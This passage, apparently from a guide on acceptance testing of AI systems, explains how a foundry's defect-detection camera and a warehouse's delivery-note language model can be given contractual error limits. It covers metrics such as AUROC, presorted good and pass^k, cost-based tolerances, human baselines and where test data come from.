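In an invented example, a system has error rates of 2%, 3%, 5%, 8% and 12% on increasingly blurred pictures, which add up to 30%. If AlexNet's error rates add up to 75%, the system's corruption error for blur is 30/75, or 40%. If its corruption error for fog is 60% and no other kinds of damage are tested, the mean is 50%. Dividing by AlexNet's total was meant to balance easy and hard kinds of damage, and it let researchers compare models on a common scale. That scale has little meaning for a foundry, because nobody uses AlexNet to inspect castings and the total combines mild blur, which occurs daily, with severe blur that the operating domain may exclude.

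### Why a good ranking can fail on the line

Most research on defect detection reports a metric called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It measures how well a system's scores put defective parts above good ones. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) gives the formula as a count of pairs:

AUROC = pairs in which the defective part has the higher score / all pairs of one defective and one good part

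Random scores give 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. An example test has four defective and five good castings, with a decision cut-off of 50. In dim light, every score rises by 25 because the system treats dark pictures as unusual.

| | Scores of defective castings | Scores of good castings | AUROC | Missed | Falsely rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light | 70, 62, 55, 38 | 40, 29, 24, 20, 10 | 95% | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
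| Dim light | 95, 87, 80, 63 | 65, 54, 49, 45, 35 | 95% | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 |

The system ranks 19 of the 20 pairs correctly in both lights. The AUROC stays at 95% because the order of the scores hasn't changed, but in dim light the camera on the line rejects two out of five good castings. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it is calculated without a cut-off, while the installed camera uses one. If only missed defects were counted, the camera would even seem to have improved in dim light.

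*RankShift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 98.3% for its anomaly detection method on one set of computer logs, which means the method ranked anomalies above normal data almost every time. But with the cut-off set to limit false alarms to 5%, it found only 21.3% of the anomalies, because the rest scored below the cut-off.

AUROC does not measure how far apart a detector's scores for good and defective parts are. *Bounded AUKS* (2026) illustrates how two detectors can both reach an AUROC of 100%, one with a wide gap between the two groups of scores and the other with a narrow one. When the gap is narrow, a small change in lighting is enough to push parts across the cut-off.

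### Presorted good at 2%

Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, who work at the car-parts supplier Valeo and at Intel, use a metric from industry called "presorted good at 2%". They move the cut-off to the point where the system misses 2% of the defective parts and then count the good parts it passes:

presorted good at 2% = share of good parts passed when the miss rate is 2%

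The result shows how much work the system saves the human inspectors, who would have to check every part it rejects. It also fits the foundry's contract well. With a miss rate of 2% and a false-reject rate of 3%, the system passes 97% of the good parts.

Baitieva and colleagues ran eight detection methods on eight collections of product images. On four of the collections, the method with the best AUROC also had the best presorted good. On the other four it did not:

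| Image collection | Best by AUROC | Its AUROC / presorted good | Best by presorted good | Its AUROC / presorted good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTAD | PatchCore | 95.5% / 67.3% | CSFlow | 95.1% / 71.5% |
| VIADUCT (part) | PatchCore | 86.5% / 49.6% | SimpleNet | 85.8% / 53.5% |
| MVTec LOCO | SimpleNet | 84.3% / 29.5% | CSFlow | 81.6% / 30.4% |
| VAD | PatchCore | 88.0% / 16.5% | MMR | 87.6% / 27.6% |

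In the first three rows, the differences in presorted good are at most about four points and might not appear again if the experiment were repeated. The difference in the last row, for VAD, is more serious. VAD contains 5,000 images of one product with more than 20 types of real defect. PatchCore ranks first on it by AUROC but only fifth by presorted good. MMR scores 0.4 points lower on AUROC but passes two-thirds more good parts than PatchCore.

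All of these results also fall far short of what the foundry wants. The best presorted good in the comparison was 82.8%. At that level, the foundry's camera would reject about 1,700 good castings a day instead of 297. Part of the gap arises because the eight methods learned only from good parts and were given images of only 256 by 256 pixels. With 512 by 512 pixels, PatchCore's average over three of the collections rose from 40.9% to 60.0%. A reader could not tell how large the gap is from AUROC values in the nineties.

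Presorted good has a serious weakness for acceptance testing because the testers set the cut-off on the test images themselves, after looking up which parts are defective. If they then test in dim light (Baitieva and colleagues also tried altered images), they set it again. The score therefore shows what the system could achieve if somebody adjusted it perfectly for each condition. In the small test above, raising the cut-off to 75 would make the dim-light camera perform exactly as well as the normal one, but the installed camera would still use 50 and keep rejecting good castings.

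A supplier can report a score of 97% in each of the twelve conditions and still deliver a camera that fails in most of them. To detect such failures, the parties have to fix the cut-off before the test and keep it unchanged throughout. If the supplier wants to adjust the cut-off to the site, it has to do so beforehand, on castings that are not used in the test.

The percentage is also meaningful only if the test includes enough defective parts. Zhang and colleagues' test had 36 defective valve bodies, and 2% of 36 is less than one part.

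### Losses within a condition and between conditions

An October 2026 image test by Efe and Temizel distinguishes a ranking that gets worse from scores that move. They looked at logical anomalies, meaning products with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts, such as a juice bottle whose label shows the wrong fruit. They used seven versions of the test images: the originals, three darker versions and three in which the product appeared smaller. These changes don't alter the product's parts, so the correct answer for each image stayed the same.

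They first calculated the AUROC for each altered version separately and took the average. They then gave every image one of the seven versions at random and calculated a single AUROC for the mixture, repeating the draw 100 times. This gives two parts that add up to the whole drop:

drop within conditions = AUROC on the originals − average AUROC of the altered versions

drop between conditions = average AUROC of the altered versions − AUROC of the mixture

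In the small test above, the AUROC is 95% in both normal and dim light, so the drop within conditions is zero. If the testers put all 18 photographs together, there are 80 pairs, and the system gets 8 of them wrong. For instance, a good casting in dim light scores 65 while a defective one in normal light scores 62. The AUROC of the mixture is therefore 90%, and the drop between conditions is 5 points.

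The results for six detectors, averaged over five products, were as follows.

| Detector | Originals | Average of altered versions | Mixture | Drop within conditions | Drop between conditions | Worst single version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efe and Temizel's own | 93.2% | 92.8% | 92.5% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 91.0% |
| CSAD | 97.7% | 75.0% | 68.1% | 22.7 | 6.9 | 61.9% |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 85.6% | 62.3% | 10.8 | 23.3 | 78.0% |
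| LogSAD | 89.2% | 77.5% | 73.9% | 11.7 | 3.6 | 67.6% |
| PatchCore | 75.4% | 68.3% | 65.7% | 7.1 | 2.6 | 57.3% |
| AnomalyCLIP | 57.3% | 54.8% | 54.3% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 53.5% |

CSAD and SALAD performed best on the original images, but both fell below LogSAD on the mixture, for different reasons. CSAD mostly lost its ability to tell good products from defective ones in altered images. SALAD kept more of that ability, but its scores changed with the lighting and the size of the product.

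Calculating a separate AUROC for each test condition can hide poor performance. SALAD's row shows 78.0% for its worst single version but 62.3% for the mixture, which is what a production line delivers when the light changes during the day. Separate reporting is safe only if the same cut-off applies in all conditions.

The customer can also use the split to choose a repair. If most of the loss lies between conditions, the customer can install a light meter and have the system switch to a different cut-off below a certain brightness. This would help little with a detector like CSAD, because its scores no longer reliably rank defective parts above good ones, and changing the cut-off doesn't change the ranking. In that case the foundry has to keep the light constant or buy another system.

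Efe and Temizel made only two kinds of changes to the images, both by computer. Real dim light also adds sensor noise and uneven shadows, so their own detector's loss of 0.7 points does not guarantee a similarly small loss in a foundry. The other detectors' failures are a firmer finding, because two simple changes were enough to cause them.

### When the output is text

The obvious metric for the warehouse's language model is the share of fields it fills in correctly, but many delivery notes can contain errors even when that share is high. A note with a sender, an order number and five lines of article number and quantity has 12 fields. If the model gets 99% of fields right and errors are independent, only 0.99¹² ≈ 89% of notes are entirely correct, and about 45 of the day's 400 notes contain an error. Errors that cluster on badly scanned pages would affect fewer notes.

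Patel and colleagues measured both shares on 750 artificial cheques with four fields each. Their main score is F1, which combines precision (how many of the reported values are right) and recall (how many of the values on the page the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5, a model from 2025, had the highest F1 of the commercial systems, 0.928, but got all four fields right on only 41.7% of the cheques. GPT-4.1, reading the image directly, had a lower F1, 0.909, but got all four fields right on 45.4%. Dates were the main problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported almost anything that looked like a date, so its recall on dates was 99% but its precision was only 31%. If a contract required only that the right date appear somewhere in the output, the model would have scored nearly perfectly on that field.

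Bad scans affect some metrics much more than others. Anvari (2026), in *From Pixels to Pairs*, gave language models the text of 347 receipts, once as a clean transcription and once as a text-recognition program had read it. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 99.5% at finding the required fields on the clean text and 99.4% on the noisy version, but the share of fields with exactly the right value fell from 68.7% to 57.4%. In one case the text-recognition program had garbled the date 7/6/2016 into "7/0z018", and the model turned this into 7/02/2018, which a clerk would have no reason to check because it looks like a proper date.

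Anvari also calculates an F1 score for each value from the words it shares with the right answer, so a near miss gets partial credit. This is reasonable for long addresses but not for a warehouse's article names. If the model reads "valve body 4" as "valve body 1", two of three words match and the value scores 0.67, but the stock system books the wrong part. Anvari's metrics also ignore any fields that the model adds. The warehouse should count an invented delivery line as an error.

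Models that score similarly on good scans can score very differently on poor ones. In *VAREX* (2026), reducing the resolution from 200 to 50 dots per inch lowered the scores of Google's Gemini models by 1.7 to 3.5 points. Several medium-sized open models fell by 38 to 40 points, from above 93% to the mid-50s.

Language models add another complication, because the same page can produce different answers on different runs. To measure this, testers run each page n times and calculate the share of pages that the model gets right in every one of k runs, known as pass^k. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), a test of medical question answering that reports clean and noisy conditions separately, uses this formula, where cᵢ is the number of correct runs for page i and N is the number of pages:

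pass^k = (1/N) × sum over all pages of [ways to choose k runs from the cᵢ correct ones / ways to choose k runs from all n]

A page that the model reads correctly in three of four runs contributes 3/6, or 0.5, for k = 2 and 0 for k = 4. When k equals n, the result is the share of pages the model read correctly in every run.

A single run can hide large differences in how consistently models solve the same tasks. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both solved 29% of the tasks in a single run, but GLM-5.2 solved 16% in all eight runs and Kimi K3 almost none. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in the test, solved 69% in a single run and 44% in all eight. If its failures had been randomly distributed across tasks, it would have solved only about 5% in all eight runs, so most of the failures must recur on the same tasks.

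Some benchmarks also report how often a model succeeds at least once in several attempts. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests models on business software, omits this figure because repeated attempts raise it. The figure would be just as misleading in the warehouse, where nobody knows which of five readings is right.

Agreement between runs does not prove correctness either, as *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) notes for models that hardly vary. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) splits agreement into cases that are right every time and cases that are wrong in the same way every time. Suppose the warehouse's model reads 100 notes five times each. It gets 90 right in all runs, makes the same mistake in all runs on 4, and varies on 6. Agreement is 94%, but pass^5 is 90%. The warehouse could catch some of the six by reading every note twice and comparing the results,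 but this would not catch the four that are wrong in the same way every time.

### Metrics for the contract

A contract needs metrics that both sides can recalculate from a list of castings and verdicts, and that relate to something the customer pays for. The miss rate and the false-reject rate meet both requirements. Each missed defect may come back as a complaint, and each false reject takes up an inspector's time. The parties should set limits on both rates for every test condition and keep the same set-up throughout the test. The simplest set-up is a single cut-off. If the system switches cut-offs based on a light meter reading, the switching rule is part of what the supplier delivers, and the test has to include it.

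When every condition has a limit, the worst result automatically determines whether the system passes. The performance drop is still worth reporting because it shows the customer which lamp to replace or which lens to clean first. A limit on the drop is a reasonable addition when the customer particularly wants consistent quality across conditions, but it should never be the only limit.

AUROC and presorted good are more useful before the contract is signed than as terms in it. A customer comparing three suppliers whose scores are scaled differently can use these metrics to see which system has the most potential. AUROC is also helpful after a failed test. If it is still high in the condition where the system failed, recalibration may be enough. If it has fallen sharply, the supplier probably has to train a new model.

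For the warehouse, the equivalents of the two error rates are the share of exactly correct values for each kind of field and the share of notes with every value correct. The fields need different limits because a wrong quantity matters more than a misspelt sender. In service the model reads each note once, so these shares should be averaged over several runs. Pass^k should be reported with them because it shows whether the model would fail on the same notes if the parties repeated the test.

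The contract also has to define how to count cases without an answer. Suppose the camera diverts 10 of 100 defective castings to an inspector and misses 2 of the rest. The miss rate is 2% of all defective castings but 2.2% of those the camera sorted itself, and that difference could decide whether the system passes. For text, Patel and colleagues counted unreadable output as an error in every field. Their smallest model produced such output for 30.7% of the cheques even after training, so leaving those cheques out would have made it look far better than it was.

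## How much tolerance to require

The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires a limit before the test and a written justification for it, based on the task, the domain, the specific use and existing good practice. It gives no numbers for any task, which is sensible because a miss rate that is fine for garden furniture may be unacceptable for brake parts. The parties therefore have to negotiate limits such as the foundry's, a miss rate of at most 2% and a false-reject rate of at most 3%. A party that gives no reasons for its figures will probably end up with the other side's.

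The parties can base the required tolerance on the cost of errors, the performance of the current inspection, the amount of disturbance that people tolerate, or the system's own results under normal conditions.

### What errors cost

Suppose a missed defect costs the foundry 200 euros for the complaint and the replacement, and a false reject costs 2 euros because an inspector has to check the casting again. (These figures are invented, as are all those for the foundry and the warehouse below.) With 100 defective and 9,900 good castings a day, this gives

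one point of miss rate = 1% × 100 × 200 euros = 200 euros a day

one point of false-reject rate = 1% × 9,900 × 2 euros = 198 euros a day

A missed defect costs a hundred times as much as a false reject, but there are 99 times as many good castings, so the two effects nearly cancel out. A camera exactly on both limits causes errors worth 994 euros a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the foundry pays now:

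| Cost per day | Inspectors today | Camera on both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Missed defects | 1,000 euros (5%) | 400 euros (2%) |
| False rejects | 198 euros (1%) | 594 euros (3%) |
| Wages, or purchase and upkeep of the camera | 1,800 euros | 1,000 euros |
| Total | 2,998 euros | 1,994 euros |

If management wants to save at least 1,000 euros a day, the camera's errors may cost at most 998 euros a day, and both limits can only just be met.

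Many pairs of limits would fit this budget, though. A camera that misses 4% of defects and rejects 1% of good castings also costs 998 euros a day, yet it fails the contract. The supplier could therefore propose a single limit on total cost and choose the decision cut-off itself. That is a fair offer if the foundry trusts its own figures. But it has a reason to refuse, because the 200 euros is an average over many cheap complaints and a few very expensive ones. A single cracked valve body could lead a carmaker to send back a whole delivery. A separate limit on misses gives the foundry some protection if it has underestimated their cost.

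By the same arithmetic, a stricter requirement can cost the foundry more than it saves. Lowering the cut-off reduces misses but increases false rejects. If halving the miss rate from 2% to 1% doubles the false-reject rate from 3% to 6%, the foundry saves 200 euros a day on misses but spends an extra 594 on false rejects. If a customer requires zero missed defects, the camera may reject almost every part.

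Cost is the best place to start when the damage is purely commercial, because the two sides can check each other's arithmetic and argue about one figure at a time. But the figures change with conditions at the site. If a worn tool triples the share of defective castings to 3%, each percentage point of miss rate costs 600 euros a day instead of 200. The cost of a false reject can also rise above 2 euros, because if one inspector can recheck 400 castings a day, the 401st requires a second inspector. If a bad casting could injure somebody, the result depends mostly on the price the foundry puts on an injury, so a cost calculation is a poor way to set the tolerance.

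### What the inspectors achieve today

The table assumes that inspectors miss 5% of defects, but many companies don't know this figure. The foundry could measure it by mixing castings with known defects into normal production and counting how many the inspectors miss. Neither the customer nor the supplier could easily object to using the measured rate as the camera's limit, because a camera that stays below it does better than the inspectors it replaces, and their results show that the rate is achievable.

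A court may also consider human performance if the contract contains no number. *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, discusses a fictitious company that inspects bags for metal with X-rays and AI. Its inspection contract requires only "commercially reasonable care and skill". Under specific conditions, the system finds about 98% of foreign objects of 1 mm or more, and people check the images for which its result is uncertain. In the fourth year, the system misses a 2 cm box-cutter blade hidden behind a part of the bag, and the blade injures a buyer.

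METI compares such a system with a reasonable person doing the same work. It cites a 2014 Tokyo District Court decision about manual X-ray inspection under an oral agreement that did not specify a precision. The court expected the inspection company to meet the level at which a person of average attentiveness would typically find most of the objects, but not to find every one. METI considers that the AI in its example exceeds this level.

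The guidance is mainly about injuries to third parties, and courts don't have to follow it. It still gives an idea of how little a customer can count on if the contract doesn't specify a tolerance, since "most" objects could mean 80% or 98%.

Human performance is hard to measure because inspectors look more carefully when they know about a test, and the same person may do worse at the end of a night shift. The comparison also has to cover the same conditions. If inspectors miss 5% of defects in normal light and 8% in dim light, a camera that misses 2% and 12% is better in normal light but worse in dim light. Inspectors also do useful things that a miss rate leaves out, such as calling the shift leader after five cracked castings in a row.

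The customer may be buying the system because its inspectors' current performance is not good enough. If a foundry is losing customers because its inspectors miss 5% of defects, a camera that misses 4.9% will not solve the problem. Human performance therefore works best as a minimum, and the cost calculation determines how much better the camera has to be.

### What people can still see

Hu and colleagues use human performance to find out how strong a disturbance a vision system should withstand. One can lay out their argument in four steps:

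1. The system takes over a task that people do by eye.
2. Up to a measurable amount of change in a picture, people decide as well as they did before.
3. Up to that amount, the picture must still contain the information that the decision needs.
4. The system's performance should therefore not fall either.

For the second step, Hu and colleagues measure change with visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that compares an altered picture with the original and estimates how good it looks to people. A value of 1 means perfect quality. The settings of an image-editing program wouldn't work as a measure, because making a picture brighter improves it if it was dark but makes it worse if it was already bright.

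visual change = 1 − VIF

They set the visual change to 0 if people can't see the alteration or if it improves the picture.

Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 participants online to find out how much change people tolerate. Participants saw each photograph for a fifth of a second and decided whether it showed a car. Some photographs were originals, and others had one of eight alterations, such as blur, frost or sensor noise, which the researchers chose using the CV-HAZOP checklist. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. Five people judged each picture, which made 80,000 judgements. The researchers then sorted the pictures by visual change and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse.

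For frost, people's accuracy held steady up to a visual change of 0.84, and their verdicts stayed consistent with those on the originals up to 0.91. A system must therefore be right as often as it is on the original pictures up to 0.84, and keep its verdict as often as it does on barely altered pictures up to 0.91. These values describe how much frost can alter a picture before people start to struggle, and are not error rates.

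None of the 13 image classifiers in the study met the requirements with 95% confidence, but they did better than this result suggests. The six that classified ordinary photographs lost at most about half a percentage point of accuracy under the alterations tested. ResNet50, a widely used model, fell from 99.53% to 99.08% when the researchers added noise. The rule allowed no drop and also required a safety margin for chance, which was about one percentage point for this model. ResNet50 could not have passed, because it would have needed about 100.5% accuracy on the noisy pictures.

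The other seven models worked on very small, blurry pictures, and some had serious losses of up to eight points. A contract based on this idea should therefore allow a small drop and require testing enough castings to distinguish it from chance variation.

**People and cameras fail on different pictures.** A camera may miss a faint pattern that every inspector sees, and it may correctly read a picture that looks almost black to a person. This doesn't weaken the argument much, because the third step uses people only to show that the information is still in the picture. It does defeat the reverse argument, which suppliers may be tempted to make, that a camera should be allowed to fail wherever a person would. If the foundry has written 400 lux into the operating domain and its inspectors struggle below 500, the camera still has to work at 400, because the supplier agreed to that.

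**Human performance can't set the required tolerance when a machine is bought to find defects that people miss.** If the foundry wants to find pores that no inspector can see at belt speed, people already fail on the undisturbed pictures, so the limit has to come from costs or from the foundry's own customers. For defects that people do see, human performance still gives a minimum.

The study dates from 2022, so the failure of the 13 models it tested is weak evidence about a camera on sale in 2026. The method is still useful because it needs only a system's inputs and outputs, so it works for any model. But the foundry can't reuse the study's limits, because they depend on the pictures used. On the small, blurry pictures, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84, even though the task was still recognising cars.

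The foundry would have to repeat the experiment with its own castings, which is relatively easy because light can be measured in lux. It could photograph 200 defective and 200 good castings at 800, 600, 400 and 300 lux and show the pictures to its inspectors, without showing any inspector the same casting twice. If they find 95% of the defects at 800 and 600 lux, 94% at 400 and only 81% at 300, then 400 lux is a fair lower limit for the operating domain. At 300 lux, the supplier could argue that the pictures no longer contain enough information.

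The inspectors must judge the camera's pictures, since a person who can turn a casting in the hand has more information than the camera. They also need an agreed viewing time, because they will probably cope with worse light if they can look for five seconds instead of a fifth of a second.

An experiment like this gives the range of light in which the camera must work, but the foundry still needs the cost calculation to decide how many errors to allow in that range. The formula for visual change also suits only disturbances that weaken a picture or add noise to it. For a turned casting or a shiny film of release agent, the parties can keep using the angle and the reference photographs in the domain table.

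### The system's own baseline

If nobody sets a limit at the start of a project, ISO requires one during development, based on a first measurement of the system's performance. For example, if a pilot camera misses 1.5% of defects in normal light, the parties might agree that it may miss at most two percentage points more under any test condition. This suits projects in which neither side knows what is possible, perhaps because the alloy is new and nobody has inspected it before. Both sides can then base the limit on the same measurement from the line.

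A baseline measures only what the system can do, not what the foundry needs. If the pilot camera misses 6% of defects, the same rule would allow it to miss 8%, and missed defects would then cost 1,600 euros a day, up from 1,000 today.

A baseline is more useful for checking a limit that the foundry has already derived from its costs. If the limit is 2% and the pilot camera misses 6%, the parties learn early that they need better lighting or a different system, or should drop the project. Raising the limit to 6% because the pilot camera can meet it would be a mistake. The higher limit would also apply for a long time, since ISO requires regular checks against the same limits during operation.

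### One average or a limit for each condition

If the camera misses 10% of defects in dim light, which occurs 10% of the time, and 1% otherwise, its average miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, which passes a limit of 2%. More than half of the missed defects then come from the tenth of production inspected in dim light.

The supplier can defend the average with the customer's own argument about costs. A day with 1.9 missed defects costs 380 euros, whichever lamp was on. A strict limit for every condition also forces the supplier to work on situations that hardly ever occur, which raises the customer's price.

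But the average changes with the mix, as it did with the two alloys. If dim light makes up 40% of production in December, the miss rate rises to 4.6% and the cost to 920 euros a day. Missed defects also cluster in deliveries made in dim light, which contain about one bad casting in 1,000, compared with one in 10,000 for deliveries made in normal light. A low average doesn't help the carmaker that receives a delivery made in dim light. The average also doesn't show that bringing dim light up to the normal level would save 180 euros a day, so a new lamp might pay for itself within weeks.

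With separate limits, as with the worst result as a metric, each added condition makes a good camera more likely to fail by chance. This is a reason to use a short list of conditions and larger samples, but not to go back to a single average, which would pass the camera that fails in dim light no matter how many castings the foundry tested.

ISO's draft also supports separate limits. It requires testers to judge each part of the domain against its own limit and to justify how they divided the domain. Without that justification, the customer could keep splitting the results after the test until some small group of castings failed, and the supplier could combine results from dim and bright light to hide a problem.

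The limits need not be equal. In the foundry's domain, about 40% of castings arrive under normal conditions, 42% with one difficulty and 18% with two or more. If the parties allow miss rates of 1%, 2% and 4% for these groups, a camera on all three limits averages

0.40 × 1% + 0.42 × 2% + 0.18 × 4% = 1.96%

The overall miss rate stays within 2%, and the supplier is allowed more misses where the task is hardest. However, the overall rate depends on the expected mix of inputs, and proving a miss rate of at most 1% takes a larger sample than proving one of at most 2%.

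The foundry and its supplier choose a simpler rule, with limits of 2% and 3% in each of the twelve test conditions, so that the mix of conditions no longer matters. If the supplier can't promise 2% when several difficulties coincide, it can ask for 4% in those cases. This would affect 18 defective castings a day, so the two extra percentage points would mean 0.36 more misses, at a cost of 72 euros a day. The supplier could offer a lower price in return.

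### Limits for delivery notes

The warehouse's language model reads 400 notes a day with five delivery lines each, which makes 2,000 quantities. If a wrong quantity costs 30 euros to sort out and a misspelt sender costs 1 euro, each percentage point of error costs 600 euros a day for quantities and 4 euros for senders. With limits of 0.2% for quantities and 5% for senders, the errors would cost at most 140 euros a day.

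The warehouse can measure its clerks' error rate more easily than the foundry can measure its inspectors'. Two clerks independently type in the same notes, and a third person settles any differences. This misses an error only when both clerks make the same one.

The argument from human sight also applies here, with legibility as the standard. If a clerk can read a phone photograph of a note, the model should be able to read it too. If two clerks disagree about a smudged digit, the model should request a manual check. The contract needs a strict limit on wrong values and a looser one on these requests, because a clerk might take a minute to type in a missing value, but a plausible wrong quantity goes straight into the stock system and isn't noticed until the shelf is empty.

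### Whether a supplier can guarantee the result

The supplier may refuse to guarantee a proposed tolerance figure. The Japan Deep Learning Association's handbook on AI quality in contracts, *契約締結におけるAI品質ハンドブック* (2021), describes negotiations that stall because one side demands guaranteed performance, and disputes that arise because accuracy is disappointing after installation.

Japan's economy ministry (METI) set out the two positions in its 2018 contract guidelines for AI and data, *AI・データの利用に関する契約ガイドライン*. Suppliers say nobody knows whether a suitable model is possible until someone has tried to build it, and they can't guarantee results on unseen data. Customers say they have paid for the development and supplied valuable data, so they want a finished system that meets a certain standard.

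Suppliers have good technical reasons not to guarantee performance unconditionally. METI cites distribution shift and rare events that the training data may not reflect. When a system performs poorly, it can also be hard to tell whether the data, the settings or a programming error is the cause. A supplier that guaranteed a camera's miss rate without conditions would be responsible even for misses caused by the foundry's own lamps, alloys and dirty lenses.

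From the customer's side, this can look like an excuse. The foundry is paying for a machine that sorts castings, not for an attempt at a model. A pump maker doesn't control the customer's water either, but it still promises a certain flow within a stated range of pressure. In *8 Points about AI Development Agreements*, the Japanese law firm Storia Law reports that the question it hears most often at seminars takes the customer's side. The people asking understand why a supplier can't vouch for unknown data, but find it hard to accept that a customer who has paid a large sum gets no assurance at all.

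METI only partly agrees with the suppliers. It notes in a footnote that ordinary software may also be hard to guarantee on unknown inputs, so the difference is one of degree. In another footnote, it accepts that a guarantee on known inputs can be reasonable if the parties define the evaluation data and conditions suitably. It also warns businesses not to be dazzled by "AI" as a magic word. Technical uncertainty is one factor in deciding who bears a risk, and the parties can also deal with that risk by adjusting the price, tying payment to results, or not going ahead with the deal.

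If the contract doesn't set a required tolerance, the customer will probably lose a dispute over it. METI expects the supplier's duty in that case to depend on factors such as the system's purpose, the supplier's skill and the price. It thinks it is often difficult to conclude from these that the supplier promised a particular result on unknown inputs.

METI's checklist for AI contracts, *AIの利用・開発に関する契約チェックリスト* (2025), tells customers to check whether the supplier must deliver a completed result and what the acceptance conditions are. It notes that contracts for ready-made AI services sometimes exclude warranties broadly, while development contracts often require the product to match its specification. A foundry that rents its camera system as a standard service should read the exclusions before negotiating how much tolerance to require.

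The supplier and the foundry can compromise by tying the limit to a stated domain and a test set. The supplier then promises that the camera will miss at most 2% of the defects in a set of castings that represents the conditions in the domain table. This limits the promise to conditions the supplier has read and can test. The foundry gets a promise about the camera's performance, which is worth more than a promise of effort. A guarantee based on clean pictures from the supplier's laboratory would be easy to give but nearly worthless. Storia Law recommends guaranteeing performance on evaluation data that the supplier has not used for training, and adds that the data must reflect what the system will encounter at the workplace.

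One remaining disagreement is over what "known" evaluation data means. METI and Storia Law consider a guarantee feasible for such data, and a supplier may take this to mean that it gets to see the test images. It could then tune the camera to them, even without training on them. The foundry can keep the test set sealed and give the supplier other castings from the same source, the domain table and the definition of a defect. The supplier then knows what kind of data to expect without having seen the castings in the test set.

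Agreeing on the limit later also helps, because the suppliers' argument is strongest on the day of signing, when no model exists. ISO requires the limit only before the test, which may be months later, and METI recommends developing AI in stages and deciding after each whether to continue. The foundry could pay for a pilot on its own line, agree on the limit afterwards and only then order the full system. By then, both sides will have seen the camera work under the foundry's lamps, and the supplier can no longer argue that it has no idea what to expect. The foundry should work out its costs before it sees the pilot's result, so that the limit doesn't simply follow that result.

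Results on the test set don't determine who pays for a kind of defect that first appears a year later. To cover the early months, the foundry could hold back a tenth of the price until the camera has met the limits for three months in production, and the supplier could reasonably charge more for accepting this. An inspector would have to keep checking a sample of the castings that the camera passes, because the foundry would otherwise learn of a missed defect only when a customer complained.

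## Where the test data come from

A limit of 2% on missed defects means little until both sides know which castings the testers will count. The foundry can draw on five sources. (All figures for the foundry and the warehouse below are invented.)

| Source | Realism | Cost | Who can bias the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of sample parts | Real parts, but in an unnatural mix | Months of collecting, then cheap to reuse | Whoever picks the parts |
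| Current production | Real parts in the real mix, but only under this week's conditions | High, if somebody has to inspect every part | Whoever picks the week |
| Conditions produced at the site | Real camera and parts, staged disturbance | A few hours on the line | Whoever dims the lamp or smears the lens |
| Transformed copies of photographs | Only as good as the formula | Almost nothing | The supplier, by training on the same formula |
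| Generated images | Hard to judge | Low per image | Whoever instructs the generator |

### Sample parts and current production

The German standard VDI/VDE/VDMA 2632 Part 3 covers the acceptance of image-processing systems that sort parts into classes. It discusses the advantages and disadvantages of two acceptance concepts, one using a catalogue of samples and the other using products from current production, according to *VDMA announces VDI/VDE/VDMA 2632 Part 3 machine vision standard* (2017). The engineers' association VDI (2017) explains that engineers routinely calculate a measurement uncertainty for systems that measure something, such as a length, but had no established equivalent for systems that only sort. Sorting systems vary too much for one general scheme, so the standard offers procedures and typical examples as guidance.

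For its catalogue, the foundry might collect 200 defective and 200 good castings, measure every pore under a microscope, and run the same castings past the camera in each of the twelve test conditions. This works well for measuring the miss rate, because the testers know which castings are defective before they start.

The choice of castings can bias the result. Many quality departments keep a drawer of defects for training new inspectors, and it mostly holds clear examples because defects that go unnoticed are never collected. A camera will perform better on those examples than on the line. The customer could bias the result the other way by filling the catalogue with pores barely over the permitted size. Even a catalogue chosen in good faith can mislead if its mix of defects differs from production, because the miss rate changes with the mix of defects, as it does with the mix of alloys.

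Suppose 98 of every 100 defects are pores and two are cracks, and the camera misses 1% of the pores and 20% of the cracks. On the line, its miss rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 1.4%, which meets the limit. On a catalogue with equal numbers of pores and cracks, its miss rate is 10.5%. The contract has to state which mix of defects the limit applies to, and a foundry that is especially concerned about cracks should set a separate limit for them.

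Current production automatically has the right mix of castings, and it makes false rejects easy to measure. One inspector can recheck the day's 395 rejected castings and count the good ones. Missed defects are much harder to find because there are only two a day among the 9,605 castings that the camera passed, and rechecking all of those would take the same inspector 24 days. A spot check of 1,000 passed castings would find a missed defect only about one time in five.

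It therefore makes sense to measure misses on the catalogue and false rejects on production, and to use production records to weight the defect types. However many castings the inspector checks, a week in June will still include little dim light.

### Staged, transformed and generated conditions

The testers can dim the lamps to 400 lux, smear the lens until the test plate loses 15% of its contrast, and run the catalogue again without waiting for December. The real camera takes these pictures, so its lens, sensor and software all affect the result. The instruments named in the domain table show whether the light level and loss of contrast match the agreed values.

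Staged conditions are still simpler than real ones. In *From Benchmarks to Reality*, a report on a defect-detection contest, Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) mention ageing lamps and stray light sources, which can make one side of a picture brighter than the other. A dimmer darkens the whole picture evenly, so switching off one of the two lamps is closer to what will happen at the foundry.

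Software can also darken, blur or rotate existing photographs. The labels carry over, and ten thousand copies take an afternoon. But the formula leaves things out. Light arrives in photons, and a pixel that collects N of them has random noise of about √N, so

signal-to-noise ratio = N / √N = √N

A bright photograph darkened in software has less noise than a real photograph taken in dim light. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. In a quarter of the light, it collects 2,500 photons and the ratio falls to 50. Dividing the bright photograph's pixel values by four also divides its noise by four, so the ratio stays at 100, twice that of the real dim photograph. If the camera compensates for dim light with a longer exposure, the real photograph has extra motion blur instead, which the darkened copy also lacks.

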